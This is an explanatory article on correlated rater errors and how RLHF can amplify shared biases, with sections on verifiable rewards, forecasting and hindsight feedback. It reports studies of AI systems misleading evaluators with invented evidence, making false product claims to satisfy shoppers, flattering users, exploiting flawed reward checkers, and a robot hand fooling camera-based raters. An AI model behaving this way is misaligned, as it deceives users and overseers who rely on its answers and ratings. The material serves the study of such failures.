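Perhaps raters would make different mistakes if they worked separately. Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, each meant to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor in a simplified system. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million test inputs.

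Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. As many as eight failed on a few inputs. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some programmers had made equivalent logical mistakes. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some parts of the problem were harder. Working separately had prevented the programmers from copying each other, but they still had the same specification and the same difficult cases.

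Knight and Leveson identified failures by comparing each of the 27 programs with a carefully tested "gold" version, so they would have missed any mistake that appeared in all 28.

### Nine AI judges, or two

AI models now do some of the work of human raters, and developers often combine several models in the hope that their mistakes will differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong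 answers are more tempting than others, but the majority is still wrong when most models choose the same tempting answer.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Shared errors also distort evaluations, because a judge that chooses the same wrong answer as the model it grades marks that answer as correct. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

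A majority vote of many models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the votes didn't identify which one. When models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

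In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied Kish's formula to nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that only to about 2.6. Like the raters in the mixed case, the models sometimes agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. Of their unanimous verdicts, 9.1% were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% expected for independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

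The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the majority vote, 89.5% against 88.7%. Even weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the first score only to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' "shared errors" may be cases where the models were right and most people were wrong. But the models' effective number was also about two on a set of 1,000 preference comparisons with fixed correct labels. Groups of ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, but this comparison is biased in their favor because Kohli treated people as interchangeable and judged them against the majority of the same pool.

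Other panels of AI judges have also been worth only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested AI labels for online shopping, estimated that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges were worth only about two votes when it counted errors against a single correct label. Replacing one or two of the strongest judges in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

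*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average error correlation, 0.77, among three models' forecasts on 568 questions. That makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so by Kish's formula a large human crowd would be equivalent to between three and ten independent forecasters.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

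Since 2025, researchers have also trained models using only agreement among a model's own answers. The model attempts the same problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the model earns a reward for every attempt that matches it. If 9 of 16 attempts at a date problem give 4 and the rest give the correct answer, 5, training rewards the 9 wrong attempts. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the model toward giving its most common answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

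Training on majority answers works surprisingly often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model's majority answers on a mathematics test went from 66.4% correct to 85.2% without any answer key. In their explanation, each training step adds up small adjustments from a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless they push the model in the same direction.

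Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the expected adjustment shrinks to 1 − 2e of its original size but keeps its direction. With 30% flipped, it is 40% as large. They then flipped the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong answers gained one. The adjustment then lost its original direction. A bigger batch can cancel random errors but not errors that share a direction, much as adding raters cannot get past the ceiling of 1/c. A learned reward model, which favors the same kind of response on every problem, also did measurably worse than correct labels.

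Even where majority labels and correct labels pushed the model in the same direction at each step, the model trained on correct labels finished ahead. Longer training on majority labels can also sharply reduce accuracy, because a model that gave the same answer to every problem would always agree with itself and so earn full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that long training on rewards drawn from a model's own outputs can teach it to exploit the reward, after which its performance can collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp fall in accuracy once models begin to exploit the majority reward.

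The overview *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one of several safeguards that researchers have tried. The method detects when correct answers are disappearing from the model's votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. But the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so agreement can rise while accuracy falls.

### When experts are the only answer key

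Some questions have no outcome to check yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody had carried out the proposed research, so *TASTE* used the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, then discussed them with one of the other three and could revise the scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion. This is a good comparison because two people who have just talked may agree only out of politeness.

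At first, the researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the preferences of those who reported strong confidence matched 68% of the time. Discussion alone doesn't explain the improvement, because strongly confident researchers already agreed 59% of the time before it, and agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly afterward, to 49%. The 68% figure is also based on only 65 comparisons.

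The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each scored by a strongly confident researcher who put the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance.

The 77% measures agreement, although Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of the experts' accuracy. All ten researchers came from two organizations in the same field, so they may well share blind spots. A model that avoided an error the researchers shared would lose points, as the perfect rater did under the Dawid-Skene method. A model could also gain points without judging research any better. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier ratings, some models looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked.

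The researchers also had little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Recordings of the discussions partly support this concern. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time might have prevented some of these. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality, which no experiment would resolve. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and doing the research could settle many of those.

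## Which errors do raters share, and what does training do with them?

To find mistakes that most raters share, researchers need more than the raters' votes. They can write pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, such as length, or give raters questions with known answers.

### Lists, padding and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it. The model then rewrote the results to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers compared these choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose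 AI models acting as judges.

The reward models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons across the five features, and in more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's choices. People therefore slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average, so much of the reward models' preference for them can't simply reflect what the raters preferred.

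Structure is the exception, because people mostly chose lists too. The reward models disagreed with them least about lists, about 15% of the time. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In ordinary data, a list may also be the more complete answer, so some of those annotators may have been rewarding completeness.

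Lists can be easier to read, so preferring them is an error only when raters judge the layout instead of the content. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people agreed about equally often with a human's and an AI model's sentence-by-sentence comments on ableist language. Yet 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall, while 23.4% preferred the human's. The researchers attributed this to style and structure.

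Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models with extra examples in which the exaggerated answer lost. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though it rose for structure and flattery. This method brings reward models closer to the raters, so it can't correct errors the raters make.

### Agreement and a confident tone

Raters also tend to favor answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. But in the pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while the AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The two results may not conflict, because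 praise for an "insightful question" is easier to notice than agreement with a plausible mistake.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons a rater might favor answers that agree with the user. The rater may not share the user's belief but find a supportive answer kinder, or may share a false belief and mistake agreement for accuracy. For example, if a user asks how the oxygen from yeast makes bread rise, a rater who also thinks yeast produces oxygen will mark down an answer that says the gas is carbon dioxide. The researchers conjecture, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. A different rater would help only if they didn't share the mistake.

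A confident tone has a similar effect. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI model's wrong answers when it stated them plainly. When the researchers, who knew which answers were wrong, hedged only those answers, acceptance of them fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers barely changed. The test covered only 36 hedged answers, but the drop was statistically significant. When the model instead hedged according to its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong answers and 13 correct ones. Acceptance then fell by similar amounts for wrong and correct answers, and neither drop was significant.

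### The hand in front of the ball

Some errors come from what raters can't see. In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video, and the hand sometimes won their approval by hovering between the camera and the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the case to show how a false belief about what an AI did can lead raters to praise the wrong behavior. Anyone watching through the same camera is likely to make the same mistake, so adding a second camera would help more than adding many more raters.

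Raters of text have a restricted view too when they don't run the program, read the source or have time to think. But some bad labels are individual mistakes rather than the result of a shared blind spot. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's public preference dataset with the choices of eight highly rated reward models. Over 25% of the labels conflicted with the choices of at least five models, and 7% conflicted with all eight. New annotators then reviewed a sample. In the cases where they chose the same response as all eight models, against the original label, 64% of the original labels were plain blunders. One original rater had preferred advice to ask a dog what it wants for Christmas over a suggestion of a dog bed and toys.

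Few raters would repeat that choice, so more votes would probably correct it. The method is less suited to finding mistakes that most raters make, because the eight models were trained on preference data and may well have learned the same mistakes. If so, their judgments would match the bad labels.

Asking raters to explain their choices doesn't help much either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person, comparing answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, rejected one that said Lucifer is a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that people can write a sensible-looking reason for a choice they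 never made, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make raters' errors worse. They used two tasks with answer keys. In one, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests.

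The training reward imitated human judgment. For the passages, the researchers tried one reward model that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and another that had learned from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a trial run had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program. People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which:

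| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose, and in the first setting the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. When the trained model argued for a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Programs written after training were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often.

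Other researchers later examined the code and argued that flaws in the training setup had probably inflated these results. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but during training the model received only the first 482, which in most cases was too little to work out the answer. The reward models received no passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. When the critics repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

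The critics then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy then rose along with its reward. However, they reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The missing passages also didn't fully explain the earlier fall in accuracy. When the critics removed the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

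The original researchers replied that many training systems cut off long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics pointed out that the paper hadn't mentioned this. They still accepted the general idea that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and said products trained on users' feedback had already behaved this way.

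The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about what happens when whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer, as with the robot hand. The evaluators also made real mistakes, regardless of how the answers that misled them were produced.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated shop. It tested small Llama models before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. The assistant had information about each product, but the shopper could see only the price. When the assistant had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterward. When it had been told that the feature was missing or unsuitable, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

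The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the products, to estimate what they "believed" apart from what they told shoppers. They concluded that training had made the models' claims match those estimates less closely, without making the models much more confused about the facts. Hindsight feedback is based on the idea that a shopper who gave feedback after using the product might have been less satisfied.

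### A bonus of 1.5 points for confidence

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how a shared taste for confidence gets into the reward. Suppose that a correct answer is worth one point more than a wrong one, and that every rater unknowingly adds 1.5 points for a confident tone:

| Answer | Quality | Confidence bonus | Score behind the raters' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
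| Correct and hedged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and confident | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct and confident | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The confident wrong answer about bread leads the hedged correct one by 0.5, so each rater who compares them picks the wrong one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. Even if the raters choose independently, a majority of five raters picks the wrong answer 72% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 99% of the time.

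Collecting more labels makes the estimated reward more precise but doesn't remove the raters' shared error. The estimated lead for this pair has a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 labels and about 0.02 with 10,000. The estimate converges on a lead of 0.5 for the confident answer, although that answer is one point worse. Testing the reward model on new ratings won't expose the problem if the new raters add the same bonus.

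If the bonus were 0.5, the correct answer would still lead by half a point, and a large majority would nearly always choose it. A shared bias reverses a comparison only when it is larger than the difference in quality between the answers, so most of the errors it causes occur when that difference is small.

Training then shifts the model toward whatever scores highest. In an idealized version of RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the odds of one answer over another change like this:

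odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × lead in reward)

Here β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose the model initially chooses the confident wrong answer 20% of the time and the hedged correct one 80%. The wrong answer's share rises to 29% with β = 1, 65% with β = 4, and 97% with β = 10. If the reward measured only quality, training with β = 4 would instead reduce the wrong answer's share to under 1%.

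The answer that is both correct and confident still scores highest in the table, so a model that knows why bread rises can score the most by explaining it confidently. A model that doesn't know can't easily become correct, but it can always sound confident, so training is likely to teach it to do that. But in the simulated shop, the models often made false claims even when they had the right information, presumably because the truth would have disappointed the shopper.

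### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when this kind of training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that doesn't, and let r be the answer's reward. For a given question:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average, both computed over the answers the model gives before training. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones. When β is small, so that training favors high rewards only weakly, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward. When β is larger, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. If the model almost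 never agrees with the false belief before training, training with a small β will change that very little.

The researchers then relate the learned reward to the raters' choices. They average ln(P / (1 − P)) over all pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, where P is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices and there is enough data, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when this number is positive.

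Gentle training can make a model less sycophantic even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs, but only 1% choose it in a tenth, where its mistake is glaring. In log-odds, the first nine pairs contribute about +0.41 each and the tenth about −4.60. The average is slightly negative, so gentle training would make the model a little less sycophantic.

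To see how often rewards favor agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a right answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

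So the same reward model can make a language model more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. The experiment doesn't show how much of the bias toward agreeing with users came from raters, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models can favor features their raters don't. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement with the user that would stop training from increasing it. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement and to recognize which of the user's beliefs are false.

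### Could working conditions shift the ratings?

Raters might also share a mood. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that long periods of stressful or distressing work could change what raters prefer.

Suppose calm raters choose an effusively comforting answer over a measured one 40% of the time, while raters worn down by hours of disturbing material choose it 65% of the time. If 60% of the labels come from worn-down raters, the comforting answer gets 55% of the votes. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't change that share.

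Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this could happen. People might move between screening harmful content and comparing chatbot answers, and carry the strain with them, or the comparisons themselves might contain distressing material. But most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less comes from comparing answers. The paper proposes five testable predictions and an audit of publicly available models, which would look for features such as how quickly and strongly a reply validates the user's feelings. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only AI companies have. Even if the audit found these features, the models could have learned an effusive style from many other sources.

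### Is a predictable error worse than a noisy one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, included rater error in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their ratings therefore also predicts their errors. He wrote that an AI that perfectly learned to maximize those ratings would kill the people who gave them.

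Eli Tyre questions this step in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue with John Wentworth. Tyre asks why people wouldn't just lose some value in the places where the reward is wrong, if it is somewhat wrong in a predictable direction. Tyre adds that training on ratings also rewards much behavior that really is good. Wentworth replies that "bias" suggests ratings that are slightly off everywhere, which would be fine. The danger he sees is that ratings are wildly off in some situations, and that a powerful optimizer will find those situations.

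Wentworth's first examples are deliberately modest. Waiting in line may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given afterward misses most of the day. Tyre describes a resolution to read more pages per day that led to reading easier books. These examples make it plausible that ratings and real interests diverge when the ratings are optimized, but they are far from establishing a risk of human extinction.

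Neural networks can cope with many bad labels when the errors are random. They can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any single wrong one. When raters share an error, the wrong label can become the most common one, and the network learns it as readily as it would have learned the right one.

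Experiments with automatic rewards support this reply. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such rewards and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's score on a math test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker gave full reward to any arithmetic answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A reward for opening with "Certainly" did less damage, leaving accuracy at 64.3%.

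An error has to be consistent to do this much harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that when the "python" error occurred only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. Correct answers were then rewarded every time, but exploiting the error was rewarded only half the time. Similarly, a confidence bonus of 0.5 is too small to outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

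Random errors can still do harm. Rahman and colleagues found that most models stayed close to their normal results with up to 30% of reward labels wrong, but at higher rates the outcome depended heavily on the model and the subject. Wu trained reward models on human preferences with some labels reversed. With 30% reversed at random, the smaller model still predicted more than 61% of choices, where guessing would give 50%. Reversing the same share of labels only on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the signal. As random errors increased, the reward models' scores also tracked answer length more closely, so these errors may be one cause of a bias toward long answers that raters don't share.

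*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that noise in real data is often systematic and ambiguous, so tests with random labels understate the harm it does. But some systematic errors do no harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model stayed about as accurate when the researchers shifted the rating scale uniformly.

Defenders of RLHF also point out that it only adjusts a model already trained on a huge amount of human writing, and that a penalty for drifting keeps the model close to the original. Stiennon and colleagues found that when they relaxed this penalty, people at first liked the summaries better and then liked them less, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. This supports moderate training, but it also shows that a higher score doesn't always mean a better summary. Critics reply that training on so much writing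 about people may make it easier for a model to exploit their weaknesses, and that nobody has proved that a small drift is safe.

The experiments support Yudkowsky's premise that training can push a model toward a regular error. They don't test his conclusion, which is about systems far more capable than a small model doing arithmetic, and under much stronger pressure.

### Scoring what the rater thought had happened

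Lang and Forré propose keeping the raters' feedback but interpreting it differently. When a rater praises the robot hand for grasping the ball, the praise is sound, but the rater is wrong to believe that the hand grasped it. If developers knew what the rater believed, they could credit the praise to grasping instead of hovering.

In their model, people value behavior by its features, and each feature has a fixed value to them:

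rating = sum of (how far the rater believes each feature is present × its value)

true value = sum of (how far each feature is actually present × its value)

Suppose a rater gives 10 to a video in which the hand seems to grasp the ball, and 7 to one in which it seems to grasp the ball and knock over a cup. If developers know what the rater believed happened in each video, they can infer that grasping the ball is worth 10 and knocking over a cup is worth −3. They can then give 0 to a video in which the hand only hovers in front of the ball, even though the rater mistook this for a grasp and gave it 10.

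The method fails if the rater's beliefs don't vary enough. If the rater had thought that every grasp also spilled the cup, developers could infer from a rating of 7 only the combined value of the grasp and the spill, not the value of a clean grasp. Lang and Forré work out mathematically when this ambiguity disappears. They also show that developers don't need an exact model of the rater's beliefs, only one flexible enough to include the true one. Lang and Forré suggest building this model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tried this with real raters.

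The method also needs an accurate account of what the AI did. For the date-counting program, developers could assume that raters who approved it believed it handled leap years, then run it to see whether it does. For the runner's training plan, they could ask the raters how they expected it to affect the knee, but nobody will know its actual effect for months.

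## How can training use outcomes instead of first impressions?

Several training methods reward an answer based on its results rather than a rater's first reaction. Some need no raters once a test exists. Others still rely on people's opinions, but collect them after people have seen what the answer led to.

### Eight attempts at the date program

Verifiable rewards leave the least to human judgment. Suppose a model writes eight versions of the date-counting program. A computer runs each version on pairs of dates with known answers, such as 27 February and 3 March 2024, which are 5 days apart. A version earns a reward of 1 if it gets every answer right and 0 if it doesn't. A widely used training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compares each version with the rest of the group:

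advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight versions work, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The working versions each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the others about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like the two that worked and less likely to write ones like the other six. If all eight versions work, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

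For a math problem, the computer compares the model's final answer with the known answer. If the model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to write the tests, work out the answer key or state the theorem, and their mistakes carry over into the reward.

By 2026, this was a standard way to train models for mathematics and programming. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the final result. The tests can be demanding. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a benchmark task that requires a model to rewrite part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. Hidden tests compare the new version's results with the original's and require it to run at least 5,000 times as fast. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, considers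 current models very good at tasks with such complete instructions.

But a computer can score only what someone has written a check for, so it can't score the joke about accountants. We will eventually learn whether the runner's knee heals, but luck will affect the result.

### Rewarding an honest 70%

Forecasts of world events involve delay and luck too, and researchers have found a way to train on them. The model states the probability that something will happen. Once the result is known, a formula called the Brier score measures how far off the forecast was:

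Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is:

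q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 50% scores 0.25, and 100% scores 0.30. A reward based only on whether the forecast leaned the right way would treat 51% and 100% alike. Raters who like a confident tone do worse than that, because they rate the 100% forecast higher.

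Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used minus the Brier score as the reward for a fairly small language model. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and picked a random date for each question while betting was open. The model saw news headlines from before that date and gave a probability. It met each question only once, in order of time, because going over old questions again would have taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast. The researchers later added 100,000 questions that software had written, then tested the model on 1,265 newer ones from Polymarket:

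| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model after training, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model beat o1, which was probably at least ten times its size, but did much worse than people betting real money. In simulated bets of one share per question, it would still have made $52 and o1 $39, so its forecasts must have contained some information that was not reflected in the market prices.

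The details of the training algorithm can affect how extreme a model's forecasts are. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share fell to 7.9%, though the model sometimes produced gibberish or mixed Chinese with English.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out why the division distorts forecasts. It steers the model toward a target in which each outcome's weight is:

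true probability of the outcome / spread of the model's scores when that outcome happens

Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. A small change in the forecast then changes the score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The weights are therefore 0.8/1 and 0.2/4, which puts the target at about 94%. Once the forecasts reach 94%, the same calculation gives an even higher target. In experiments, the division made the model's probabilities worse but left its top choice about as accurate, so a developer who measured only accuracy wouldn't have noticed.

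Ye and colleagues also trained a model to find its own evidence. For each of 1,028 events, the model searched a news archive as it stood on various dates before the outcome was known, and made a forecast for each date. Its Brier score on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.771. These scores aren't comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues, because many questions had more than two possible outcomes and the scores add up the errors for all of them. The model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%, but its forecasts were still less accurate than the betting crowd's.

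To find the source of the improvement, the researchers had one version of the model read articles that another version had found. Better use of the same articles lowered the score by about 0.06, while better searching lowered it by only 0.011 to 0.016. In *FutureWorld* (2026), another model trained daily on questions about real events, and its forecasts had improved after eight days.

A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. If events have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 90% will score better on any one question 70% of the time than an honest forecaster who says 70%. Over 100 such questions, the honest forecaster will score better about 98% of the time. Training therefore needs many resolved questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single result can also encourage reasoning that rationalizes what happened.

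An AI model could forecast that a runner who follows the cautious plan has a 60% chance of managing ten kilometers by September, and developers could score that forecast in September. But the score wouldn't show whether the runner would have accepted a higher risk of injury to get back a month sooner, so somebody has to ask the runner.

### Rating the advice after the purchase

Hindsight feedback keeps people's judgments but collects them later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in simulated shops like the one in *Machine Bullshit*.

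A shopper who rates a chatbot straight after talking to it can only rate what the paper calls foresight value, the benefit the shopper expects. Hindsight value depends on what happens next:

foresight value = average benefit over the outcomes the user expects after the conversation

hindsight value = average benefit over the outcomes that a model of the world predicts, given what the user does

A chatbot can raise foresight value by making the user too hopeful. The model of the world doesn't take the conversation as input, so the chatbot can raise hindsight value only by helping the user make a better decision. Liang and colleagues argue that even a rather inaccurate model of the world is useful, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its predictions.

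The real benefit to a shopper is scored from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have it, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that B had 8K resolution, and the shopper bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

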